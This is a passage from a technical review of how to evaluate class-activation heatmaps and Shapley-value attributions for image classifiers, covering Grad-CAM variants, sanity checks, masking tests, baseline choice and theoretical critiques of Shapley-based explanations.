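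For VGG-16, whose head isn't linear, the reference for evaluating LIFT-CAM was permutation sampling over 10,000 orders. Two independent sampling runs agreed almost perfectly, so the reference was reliable. On 500 ImageNet images, the cosine similarity between LIFT-CAM's channel weights and the reference was 0.980, where 1 means identical proportions. KernelSHAP reached 0.708 with 512 samples and 0.994 with ten times as many. LIFT-CAM's similarity dropped to 0.924 one convolutional layer earlier and to 0.879 two layers earlier, because more nonlinear layers lie between the explained map and the score.

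Given these results, LIFT-CAM is a good way to estimate how much each channel matters with little computation, but its heatmap doesn't divide credit fairly among locations. The heatmap multiplies each channel's credit by its activation at each location, as Grad-CAM does with its weights, so a location where the channel is active still gets credit even if the model doesn't use that location.

The multiplication also counts the size of the activations twice. Suppose one channel has activations 4 and 2 with weights 3 and 0, and another has activations 40 and 20 with weights 0.3 and 0. Both add 12 to the score and have a Shapley value of 12, but the second channel counts ten times as much in the heatmap. XGrad-CAM avoids this by dividing each channel's total by the sum of its activations.

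### Sampling over locations: Shap-CAM

*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) again treats locations as the players. (It is distinct from SHAP-CAM, Jung and Oh's name for their channel-sampling reference.) Zheng and colleagues estimate Shapley values by permutation sampling, without gradients. This full Shapley estimate takes more computation than a small correction to Grad-CAM would.

Zheng and colleagues fill absent locations with the average of the feature map, where Cai uses zeros, and they explain the class probability. If we take the average separately for each channel, replacing every location with it leaves the channel's mean unchanged. In a network with pooling, the output for the empty coalition then equals the output for the full image, so by efficiency the credits must add up to zero, whatever the network predicts. With activations 4 and 2 and a head that multiplies their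 mean by 3, the credits for the raw score are 1.5 and −1.5, compared with 6 and 3 under a zero baseline. Both pairs are exact Shapley values, but with the average as the baseline, the second location appears to count against the class because its activation is below average.

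## The case for judging heatmaps by tests rather than axioms

Even if the credits in a Grad-CAM heatmap added up to the class score, a viewer couldn't check this, because the map shows colours rather than numbers, and ReLU and normalisation have already removed the scale. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) make a similar point about Integrated Gradients, whose credits do add up correctly. They expect this to make no difference to how people perceive the map, because a picture usually can't show it.

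On this view, an explanation is a tool, and a good heatmap highlights the evidence in the image, changes when the model changes, and helps someone do a job. Selvaraju and colleagues defend simplified maps by arguing that faithfulness and readability usually conflict, because a full description of the network would be perfectly faithful but unreadable.

A coarse map also leaves out detail that people may not want. On a 224 by 224 image, each cell of a 14 by 14 map covers 256 pixels. Credits for single pixels can change sharply from one pixel to the next, and they take far longer to estimate well. The axioms don't guarantee stable credits, either. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHAP and Integrated Gradients explanations can vary substantially after small changes to the input or minor updates to the model. Its stability score is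 $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the explanations before and after such a change. But a method that drew the same map for every image would score a perfect 1, so a heatmap has to pass other tests too.

### Finding the object

Localisation tests check whether the bright region of a heatmap matches the object as people have marked it, while faithfulness tests check whether that region affects the model's output. Eshghi and colleagues distinguish the two in their review because a sharp map can be unfaithful, and a faithful map can expose a shortcut that people don't want the model to use. If an X-ray classifier relies on a marker in the corner of the film, a faithful map highlights the marker and fails a localisation test where the lungs are the correct region.

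In the ImageNet box test described earlier, Selvaraju and colleagues kept every pixel above 15% of the map's maximum and drew the box around the largest connected region. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the object.

The ordinary pointing game tests heatmaps only for objects that are in the image, so Selvaraju and colleagues extended it to the network's five most likely classes, some of which may be absent. A method could reject a class by producing a map whose maximum stayed below a threshold, and a correct rejection counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for c-MWP, an earlier method for locating class evidence. The rejection step needs the map's original scale, which normalisation removes.

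In another of their demonstrations, imperceptible noise was added to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" one of about $6.5\times10^{-17}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still located them correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness, and the localisation is impressive, but the maps don't show why the network's decision was "airliner".

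### Helping people

Human studies test usefulness more directly. In the first of two studies in the original Grad-CAM paper, 43 online workers saw visualisations of photographs containing two kinds of object, such as a horse and a person. Each visualisation explained one of the two classes, and the workers had to say which. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. The improvement is clear, but the accuracy is modest, since guessing between two classes would give 50%.

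In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and AlexNet, a weaker classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers couldn't just favour the network with the right answer. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16. Both kinds of map led them to favour VGG-16, with an average score of 1.27 for Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 for guided backpropagation.

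Both studies tested Guided Grad-CAM rather than plain Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map, which adds fine detail such as fur and stripes. The results therefore support the combined map, which looks quite different from the smooth heatmaps in most applied papers.

Chattopadhay and colleagues (2017) later compared plain heatmaps in *Grad-CAM++*, which introduced a variant of Grad-CAM that gives some locations more weight than others when averaging the gradients. They showed 13 people pairs of maps for 250 images and asked which map better described the object. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM 56.08. The two performed similarly in the remaining third of cases, which brings the total to 250, so Grad-CAM++ won about 44% of the images and Grad-CAM 22%. Chattopadhay and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the model, but they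 asked only about the object, so a map could win by outlining a dog neatly even if the network had relied on the grass.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues wanted a test of attribution maps that doesn't depend on whether the maps look right. They first observed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps. A map that explains the model should change when the model's learned weights are destroyed.

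Their parameter-randomisation test compares maps from a trained network with maps from the same network with some of its weights replaced by random numbers. The cascading version randomises the top layer first, then works down until the whole network is random. Another version randomises each layer on its own. In a companion test, they trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

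Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed when the weights were random. The human studies above support Guided Grad-CAM, the version that failed. People found its pictures useful for telling classes apart, yet much of the detail in them doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

Grad-CAM's pass on the randomisation test depends partly on how we measure similarity. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness, its maps before and after randomisation were as similar as those of the two methods that failed. One possible reason is that maps enlarged from a coarse grid, as Grad-CAM's are, are smooth, and smooth maps score as similar on SSIM.

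Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the method's map still showed the outline of a bird. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high when they ignored the signs of the credits, but fell to zero almost at once when they kept the signs. They explain that the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's structure remains visible even when the gradients are random.

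This is awkward for Integrated Gradients as a visualisation, but the axioms partly require it. Suppose the image is a handwritten digit on a black background, and the baseline is black. The background pixels equal the baseline, as the black cat's pixels did earlier, so they get zero credit in both a trained network and a random one. Any map that obeys the dummy axiom will therefore show the digit's shape whatever the weights are. A test that counts this resemblance as a failure penalises the method for correctly giving no credit to pixels that cannot change the game's outcome.

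Passing the randomisation test doesn't show that the credits are right. If we reverse the sign of every credit in the maps from before and after randomisation, their rank correlation stays the same. So a method that gets every sign wrong, treating evidence for the class as evidence against it, would pass as easily as one that gets every sign right.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of sanity checks also depend on the data. In its modified tests, each image contained several objects and the task determined which one mattered, so the heatmap for a network trained to recognise the digit should differ from the heatmap for one trained to recognise the shape beside it. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either method.

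In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), randomising the network's weights changed the maps from every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified, including DeepLIFT SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values. One suggested reason is that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map might then change because of the noise, and that change would tell us little about whether the original map was accurate. All the methods compared in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) passed when the whole network was randomised, so the test couldn't rank them.

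Researchers still use the test despite these criticisms, and in 2026 Eshghi and colleagues listed it among the field's standard measures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to a new transformer and takes the low similarity between maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model "sees". That conclusion is too strong, because low similarity shows only that the map depends on the weights. The test works best as a minimum requirement, though even a failure needs interpretation, as the results for guided backpropagation show. Adebayo and colleagues described it as a step towards more rigorous evaluation rather than a final judgement on existing methods.

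### Hiding parts of the image

Masking tests try to measure faithfulness by changing the image and running the network again. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the class probability as they disappear. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores pixels in the same order. The probability should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

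We can run both tests on the earlier game, in which location A alone scores 2, A and B together score 6, and C adds nothing. A map that ranks the locations A, B, C does better on deletion than one that ranks them B, A, C, because the score drops from 6 to 0 as soon as A is removed, instead of falling to 2 first. The first map also does better on insertion, with scores of 0, 2, 6 and 6 against 0, 0, 6 and 6.

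Both tests use only the order of the credits. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two maps of three features, one with credits of 1, 2 and 3 and the other with 1, 1.1 and 100. The third feature gets far more credit in the second map, but the two maps have identical deletion curves.

The same limitation hides some of Grad-CAM's axiom violations. For the head with weights 3 and 0, Grad-CAM gave credits of 6 and 3, while the Shapley values are 12 and 0. Both methods rank the left location first, so deletion and insertion give them the same score, even though Grad-CAM credits a location that doesn't affect the head's output.

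Average drop and increase in confidence, which Chattopadhay and colleagues introduced, do use the size of the credits. They multiply the image by the normalised heatmap, so that bright regions remain and dark ones fade, and then run the network on the result. If $p_n$ is the class probability for the $n$-th full image and $q_n$ the probability for the masked one, then over $N$ images

$$\text{average drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,p_n-q_n)}{p_n}.$$

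Increase in confidence is the percentage of images for which $q_n$ is greater than $p_n$. A low average drop and a high increase are supposed to indicate a faithful map.

But average drop favours maps that keep more of the image. In the earlier pooling-head example, Grad-CAM is exact and its normalised map is 1 and 0.5. Applying this map directly to the activations of 4 and 2 changes them to 4 and 1, and the score falls from 9 to 7.5, a drop of 17%. A map that is equally bright everywhere changes nothing, so it has a drop of zero and beats the exact Shapley values on this measure, even though it is uninformative. ADCC, a composite measure that Eshghi and colleagues describe, is meant to correct for this by combining average drop with the map's complexity and coherence.

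### Two choices of Grad-CAM in 2026

Two applied papers use these tests. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs. They needed to know whether it relied on the hand or on the background, which in the photographs included brightly coloured lockers and a whiteboard covered in writing. On 200 test images, they compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and a control that ranked the pixels at random.

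| Measure | Better if | Random order | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under deletion curve | lower | 0.211 | 0.110 | 0.081 |
| Area under insertion curve | higher | 0.605 | 0.774 | 0.888 |
| Average drop | lower | – | 97.40% | 53.71% |
| Increase in confidence | higher | – | 0.50% | 7.50% |

Grad-CAM scored best on every measure, and Ahmed and Syfullah used it for the rest of their analysis. They attribute the result to the size of the bright regions. Grad-CAM++ marked a compact area around the fingers, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little beyond. They conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, some of which the sharper Grad-CAM++ map leaves out.

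The average drop alone couldn't establish this, because a broader map has an advantage on it anyway. The deletion and insertion results also favour Grad-CAM, and they are better evidence because they depend on the ranking of pixels rather than the total brightness of the map.

In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) ran the same tests on a network that identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. On 200 images, the average drop was 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++, and they too chose Grad-CAM. The evidence for Grad-CAM was weaker on the other measures. The insertion areas for the two methods were 0.932 and 0.925, barely above the 0.902 for random order. On deletion, both methods did worse than random order, with areas of 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225.

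Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and has evidence spread across it, so the network can still recognise the disease after losing one compact region. They therefore treat insertion and average drop as more informative for these images. Their explanation is plausible, but they gave deletion less weight only after both maps had scored poorly on it.

Alternatively, the random control may have done well because it scattered small changes over the whole leaf, damaging the texture everywhere without removing more of the evidence. This network is sensitive to noise. In a separate experiment, strong random noise cut its accuracy from 99.57% to 20.16%.

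Both papers also randomised the final stage and the classifier, and in both the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because they share two authors, a test protocol and much of their network design. Their choice of Grad-CAM also reverses the preference of the 13 people in the Grad-CAM++ study. Part of the difference may come from the networks and images, but the measures also assess different properties.

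Neither paper compares Grad-CAM with a method that converges to Shapley-type values, and Ahmed and Syfullah list the lack of a SHAP comparison among their limitations. The tests support choosing one heuristic over another, but they can't show whether Integrated Gradients or sampled Shapley values on the same 14 by 14 feature map would have done better.

The comparison would matter for the sign-language network because Grad-CAM isn't exact for its head. The head pools each feature map by its maximum as well as its mean, then applies several fully connected layers. The maximum sends a gradient only to the most active location, so gradients differ across the map and averaging them can credit the wrong locations. HiResCAM could have used the same gradients without averaging them, with no extra computation.

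### The main objection and the replies to it

Critics of this approach argue that its tests measure the wrong things. Localisation tests and preference studies give high scores to maps that highlight what people consider important, even when the model relies on something else. Masking tests do measure the model's response, but the masked images are unlike its training data, so a drop in confidence may come from that difference rather than from the lost evidence.

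Defenders of localisation can reply to the first charge that an accurate classifier usually relies on the object. If it recognises thousands of dogs in varied surroundings, a map that points to the dog is probably faithful too. This argument is reasonable for ordinary photographs, but it assumes that the model has no shortcut, and people often make heatmaps to look for shortcuts.

A better reply is that a heatmap only has to suggest what to check next. In the doctor–nurse example, Selvaraju and colleagues rebalanced the training images and accuracy rose, which confirmed the diagnosis even if the map contained errors.

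This works when the map raises a suspicion that someone then follows up. An investigator loses some time if the map highlights an X-ray marker that the network doesn't use. But if the map fails to highlight a marker the network does use, nobody has a reason to run the experiment that would correct the mistake. Such omissions are easier to catch in test cases built so that the experimenter knows which regions the network can use.

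To deal with unnatural images, both 2026 papers replaced missing pixels with a blurred version of the image, which is less abrupt than black. They also used a random order as a control. This helps, but different orders leave differently shaped holes, and the leaf experiment suggests that a network may be more sensitive to some shapes than to others.

Remove and Retrain (ROAR) also removes the most highly attributed pixels from the training images, trains a new network on them, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network has been trained on masked images, its accuracy doesn't fall merely because they are unfamiliar. But Li and colleagues showed that it can learn from the masks themselves. They removed 70% of the pixels from the images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using two different masks. The first removed a circle at the centre, and the second removed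 the centre and a small region at the edge whose position depended on the class. Both destroyed the object, and the original network's accuracy was below 30% with either mask. After retraining, accuracy was below 70% with the first mask but 88% with the second, because the network had learned to use the position of the missing region.

A later test, ROAD, tries to reduce this leak of class information through the shape of the mask. Like deletion, it still ignores the size of the credits. Li and colleagues therefore propose two measures that take size into account. Soundness asks how much of the attribution falls on features that really are predictive, and completeness asks how many of the predictive features the map reveals. (Their "completeness" is not the efficiency axiom, which also goes by that name.)

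Defenders of masking tests can also reply that the same objection applies to Shapley values, because estimating them means running the network on images or feature maps with many parts missing. If we can't learn how the network treats ordinary images from its output on such inputs, then the Shapley values are in doubt too, however many samples we take.

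## The case that the axioms do not secure a good explanation

The Shapley axioms determine how credit is divided within a game, but someone must first choose the players, the baseline and the value function. Some critics argue that these choices decide too much of the result. Others argue that even exact credits leave people's questions about a network unanswered.

### The baseline as half of the question

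Suppose a score is $3x$ and the input is $x=4$, so the score is 12. With only one player, efficiency requires the credit to equal the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. A baseline of 0 gives a credit of 12, a baseline of 4 gives 0, and a baseline of 6 gives −6. All three credits are exact and satisfy every axiom.

The baseline has the same effect in the image search described earlier, where a new background image moved the credit from the guitar to the guitarist. Hamilton and colleagues derive the exact credits for a search engine that pools the feature maps of both images and multiplies the results channel by channel. Let $q_k$ be the mean activation of channel $k$ in the query image, and let $A^k_j$ and $B^k_j$ be the activations of the search result and the background image at location $j$. With $Z$ locations, the credit of location $j$ is

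$$\phi_j=\frac1Z\sum_kq_k\,(A^k_j-B^k_j).$$

Without a background image, $B^k_j$ is zero and the guitar gets credit for everything it shares with the query. If the background image has the same guitar features at a location, the subtraction removes them, and the credit goes to whatever else the result shares with the query.

Hamilton and colleagues present this as an advantage. On this view, the baseline is part of the question because it is what we compare the result with, so different maps from different baselines don't contradict each other.

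This reply is good for a search engine, where the second-best result is a natural comparison, but image classifiers often have no such comparison. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) points out that computer vision has no clear definition of an absent feature. Integrated Gradients originally used a black image as the comparison, while a later method used adversarial examples, images altered slightly to change the network's answer.

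Akhtar and Jalwana propose a baseline that differs from the image by some minimum amount at every pixel but produces nearly the same output. The minimum difference prevents black pixels from getting zero credit because the baseline is also black. The similar output is meant to keep the baseline in a region where the network applies the same weights as it does to the image. But efficiency forces the credits to sum to nearly zero, however confident the network is. The resulting map can show how the evidence in different pixels balances, but it can't divide the score among them.

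The choice of baseline also matters when the network applies the same weights throughout. For the function $4x_1+x_2+2$, Akhtar and Jalwana say that the credits always have a ratio of 4 to 1, like the weights. The credits have that ratio only if both features differ from their baseline values by the same amount. For the input $(4,4)$, a baseline of $(3,3)$ gives credits of 4 and 1, but a baseline of $(3.9,2)$ gives 0.4 and 2.

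### Inputs that never occur

We can fill in absent features with a fixed baseline, or we can average the network's output over the values those features take in real data, given the features that are present. The two choices can lead to different conclusions about whether the network uses a feature at all.

Suppose each of a hospital's X-rays shows either both a shadow on the lung ($x_1=1$) and a marker in the corner ($x_2=1$), or neither, with equal probability. Three networks compute $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ respectively, so all three give the same output on every X-ray the hospital has. For an X-ray with both features, the Shapley values are as follows.

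| Network's output | Credits with fixed baseline (0, 0) | Credits with conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (reads the shadow) | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $x_2$ (reads the marker) | 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $x_1x_2$ (needs both) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |

With the conditional average, the output is 1/2 before we know anything about the film and 1 once we know either feature. Whichever feature joins first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so the marker gets as much credit as the shadow, even though the first network never reads the marker. This doesn't break the dummy axiom, because knowing the marker changes the average output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers showing that this version of SHAP can give large credits to irrelevant features.

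With the fixed baseline, the credits distinguish the three networks, but only because the method runs them on films that have a marker or a shadow but not both. No such film exists in the data, so training never tested what the networks do with one. Critics can object that the credits then depend on behaviour that has no bearing on real films.

Defenders can reply that an auditor needs to know about this behaviour, because the network that reads the marker will fail at another hospital where the marker and the disease aren't correlated. This reply is strong when the unfamiliar inputs could plausibly occur. It is weaker when grey rectangles replace parts of a photograph, because the network may be reacting to the rectangles.

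Sundararajan and Najmi brought several of these variants into one framework in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2020). According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Sundararajan and Najmi give an example where SHAP and Integrated Gradients assign different credits, and note that it isn't clear which is correct.

### What a share of the total means

The efficiency axiom requires the credits to add up to a fixed total. This is easy to interpret if each feature contributes separately, but it can give odd results if several features provide the same information. Bilodeau and colleagues report that *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) constructs simple examples where the exact SHAP values conflict with human intuition.

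Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, give an example with eight features, each either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f=\max(x_1,x_2,x_3,4x_4)+\max(6x_5,6x_6,6x_7,7x_8).$$

Feature 4 has a higher Shapley value than feature 8, even though feature 8 is worth 7 by itself and feature 4 is worth 4. Feature 8 adds 7 only if it comes before features 5, 6 and 7, which happens in a quarter of all orders. In the rest, one of them has already added 6, so feature 8 adds 1. Its Shapley value is therefore $\tfrac14\cdot7+\tfrac34\cdot1=2.5$. Feature 4 adds 4 in a quarter of the orders and 3 in the rest, so its Shapley value is 3.25.

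Chang and colleagues call this undervaluation. It occurs when features interact negatively, meaning that one adds less if another is already present. Saturation has the same effect. Their second example adds two sigmoid functions, which flatten out for large inputs. A feature with a weight of 7 gets a credit of 2.51, while one with a weight of 2 gets 3.73, because the first shares its sigmoid with another strong feature. Max pooling and softmax are standard parts of image networks, so such interactions are likely to be common there too.

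The proposed remedy, Aggregated Positive Interactions, breaks each feature's contribution into what it adds alone and how it interacts with the others, then drops the negative interactions. In the example with eight features, all the interactions are negative or zero, so each feature is credited with what it adds alone, which is 7 for feature 8 and 4 for feature 4. The method gives up efficiency whenever there are negative interactions, and here the eight credits add up to 32 for an output of 11.

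A defender of the Shapley value can accept these numbers but reject the word "undervaluation". If three other features could supply almost the same output, the output depends little on feature 8, and its small share reflects that. The disagreement is about what we want credit to measure. Someone looking for all the evidence in an image may prefer the larger credits, while someone dividing up a score needs credits that add up to it.

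### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues study a specific inference that people draw from a feature's credit, rather than what credit ought to mean. They ask how the output at an input $x$ changes if one feature changes slightly while the others stay fixed. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help. A doctor might want to know whether changing a watermark on an X-ray would affect the predicted probability of disease.

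Their theorem covers methods that are linear and complete, where completeness is the efficiency axiom. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the linearity axiom used so far. It requires that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

A single feature is enough to show the main idea. Suppose the input is $x=4$, the baseline is 0, and we want to know how a model behaves between 3 and 5. The table gives the outputs of four models, each of which is linear between the points shown.

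| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Falling | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Flat | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Rising, with a high baseline output | 12 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 0 |

The credit must equal the output at 4 minus the output at 0. It is 12 for each of the first three models, although near the input one rises, one falls and one stays flat. The first and last models are identical between 3 and 5, yet their credits are 12 and 0. A positive credit therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and the output can be sensitive to a feature whose credit is zero.

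The theorem generalises this to many features and any two candidate behaviours. Suppose someone has to decide whether a model follows behaviour 0 or behaviour 1 near $x$ and sees only the credits. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting behaviour 0, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting behaviour 1. Each is a worst case over all models that show the behaviour in question. For any decision rule based on the credits,

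$$\text{specificity}\leq1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A person who ignores the credits and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The credits therefore can't guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around $x$, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, as a black image usually does. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine either of the two local behaviours with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks can do this.

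The second assumption fails if we know that the model is linear. With a linear head and zero activations as the baseline, a location's credit determines how the score changes when we scale all its activations by the same factor. If the credit is 12, reducing them by 10% lowers the score by 1.2. The theorem therefore does not apply to the feature-map credits of a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, where Grad-CAM before ReLU is exact.

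The theorem gives Grad-CAM no advantage on other heads either. A method that violates completeness falls outside the theorem, but doesn't gain a guarantee from that. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a positive result only for the plain gradient, which correctly detects local sensitivity if the neighbourhood is small enough.

Defenders can also reply that Shapley-type credits were never meant to predict small changes, only to divide the difference between the output and the baseline output, and that the theorem does not affect that use. This is correct, but people draw the inference that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's overall hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

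The theorem describes the worst case, so trained networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 test examples, and moved single features by up to 10% of their range. They checked whether a feature's credit showed which direction of change raised the output, and whether it showed that the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

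The image results provide little evidence about heatmaps used to find regions. The features were single pixels, ten sampled per test, and the networks classified small pictures such as handwritten digits. A user of Grad-CAM usually wants to know the effect of removing a whole region rather than changing it slightly.

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly on changed inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and we want to detect an output change of 0.01 when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random trials detect a sensitive feature with a probability of at least 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they need about 20,000 trials to raise the probability of detection above 90%.

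### Irrelevant features that get credit

Credits can also mislead when features have only two values and we compute every Shapley value exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows this with small Boolean classifiers. One of them has three features and outputs $x_2$ if $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$.

Huang and Marques-Silva judge importance by minimal sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

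For the value function, they follow SHAP and use the average output when the features in $S$ are fixed and all combinations of the others are equally likely. We can work out the credits for two inputs.

| Input | Output | Minimal sufficient sets | Credit of $x_1$ | Credit of $x_2$ | Credit of $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$ | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | $\{x_1,x_2\}$ | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |

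For the first input, $x_1$ is relevant but gets no credit. If we have already fixed $x_2$, fixing $x_1$ raises the average output from 3/4 to 1. If we have already fixed $x_3$, fixing $x_1$ lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. These effects cancel, and if we fix the features in any other order, fixing $x_1$ doesn't change the average.

For the second input, $x_3$ is irrelevant because the classifier does not use it when $x_1=1$. Yet $x_3$ gets a credit of 1/8. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that both failures can occur for the same input, in functions with any even number of features that is four or more.

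None of this contradicts the dummy axiom, because $x_3$ is not a dummy. A dummy must leave the value of every coalition unchanged, but fixing $x_3=1$ before any other feature raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4. The average rises because $x_1=0$ in half of the cases, and in those cases the output depends on $x_3$. Relevance depends on what guarantees the prediction for this input, while the Shapley value also counts the effect of $x_3$ when $x_1$ is unknown.

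A fixed baseline, the usual choice for images, doesn't solve the problem. With the input $(1,0,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0,0)$, the credits are −1/2, 0 and 1/2. The irrelevant $x_3$ now gets as much credit in absolute terms as $x_1$. The relevant $x_2$ gets none, because its value is the same in the input and the baseline.

A defender can reasonably argue that the credit for $x_3$ is informative. The classifier outputs 0, and the positive credit shows that $x_3$ pushed the output towards 1 before $x_1$ overrode it. But the credit would mislead someone who took it as a sign that changing $x_3$ could change the prediction.

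Huang and Marques-Silva report that such cases are fairly common among the Boolean functions they examined. They didn't study image networks, so their results show what can go wrong with exact Shapley values but not how often it does in a heatmap. Amoukou and Brunel (2025) conclude in *Regional Explanations* that exact local Shapley values can also fail to detect locally important features, even if the features are independent.

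The critics have since changed their position. Huang and Marques-Silva argued that Shapley values were inadequate for explanation and proposed a different measure, based on listing all the minimal sufficient sets. A year later, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blamed only the value function, kept the Shapley formula and proposed new value functions for it.

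We can see why this might work by setting $v(S)=1$ if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction and $v(S)=0$ if it doesn't. For the input $(1,0,1)$, the Shapley values are then 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so the irrelevant feature gets nothing. For $(1,1,1)$ they are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so all three relevant features get credit. In this game, the dummies are exactly the irrelevant features, so the dummy axiom gives the result the critics wanted.

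But checking whether a set of features guarantees a prediction means reasoning about every possible value of the other features, which is rarely feasible for a large network. Létoffé and colleagues identify families of classifiers for which their scores are tractable, and describe a small change to the SHAP software that removes some of the problems with almost no loss of speed. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposes another definition and a practical way to estimate it, supported so far by preliminary experiments. Both papers defend the use of Shapley values, provided that the value function is changed.

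### Many local totals instead of one

The last criticism is that efficiency is too weak a requirement, because even a map that gives equal credit everywhere can be rescaled to add up to the right total. *Soft Local Completeness* reports that a map for a photograph of a jellyfish, optimised only to match the total, was mostly noise.

They therefore require the credits to match many totals. The method hides random parts of the image, runs the network on the visible part, and compares its response with the sum of the credits there. If a photograph of an owl gets a response of 0.8, and still gets 0.8 with one corner hidden, the credits in that corner should add up to zero. After many such comparisons, most of the credit should be on the owl.

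Let $r_m$ be the response when only the pixels in a set $m$ are visible, measured as the output minus the output for a black image. Let $a_i$ be the credit of pixel $i$ and $|m|$ the number of visible pixels. Apart from a constant factor, the method minimises the average over all the sets $m$ of

$$\frac{1}{|m|}\Big(r_m-\sum_{i\in m}a_i\Big)^2,$$

together with two terms that favour smooth and sparse maps.

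This formula, motivated by the objection that efficiency is too weak, is close to the regression that KernelSHAP solves to estimate Shapley values. Both methods fit credits that can be added together to predict the network's response to many coalitions. KernelSHAP uses different weights, doesn't favour smoothness, and forces the credits for the whole image to add up exactly.

Matching the total exactly does make a difference when evidence is redundant. *Soft Local Completeness* includes a picture of two copies of the same bird. The response is 0.9999 for the whole picture, 0.9992 for the left half and 0.9955 for the right half. No map can match all three, because the credits in each half would have to add up to about 1, and so would the credits in the whole picture. If we treat all the responses as 1, the Shapley values are 0.5 for each half. Minimising the formula above over these three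 cases, without the smoothness and sparsity terms, gives 0.75 for each half. These credits exceed the total by 0.5 but are closer to the response for each bird alone.

This criticism of a single total doesn't conflict with the completeness theorem of Buono and colleagues, which concerns the effect of each perturbation. The theorem is another form of the local requirement, so the two-bird picture limits both approaches equally.

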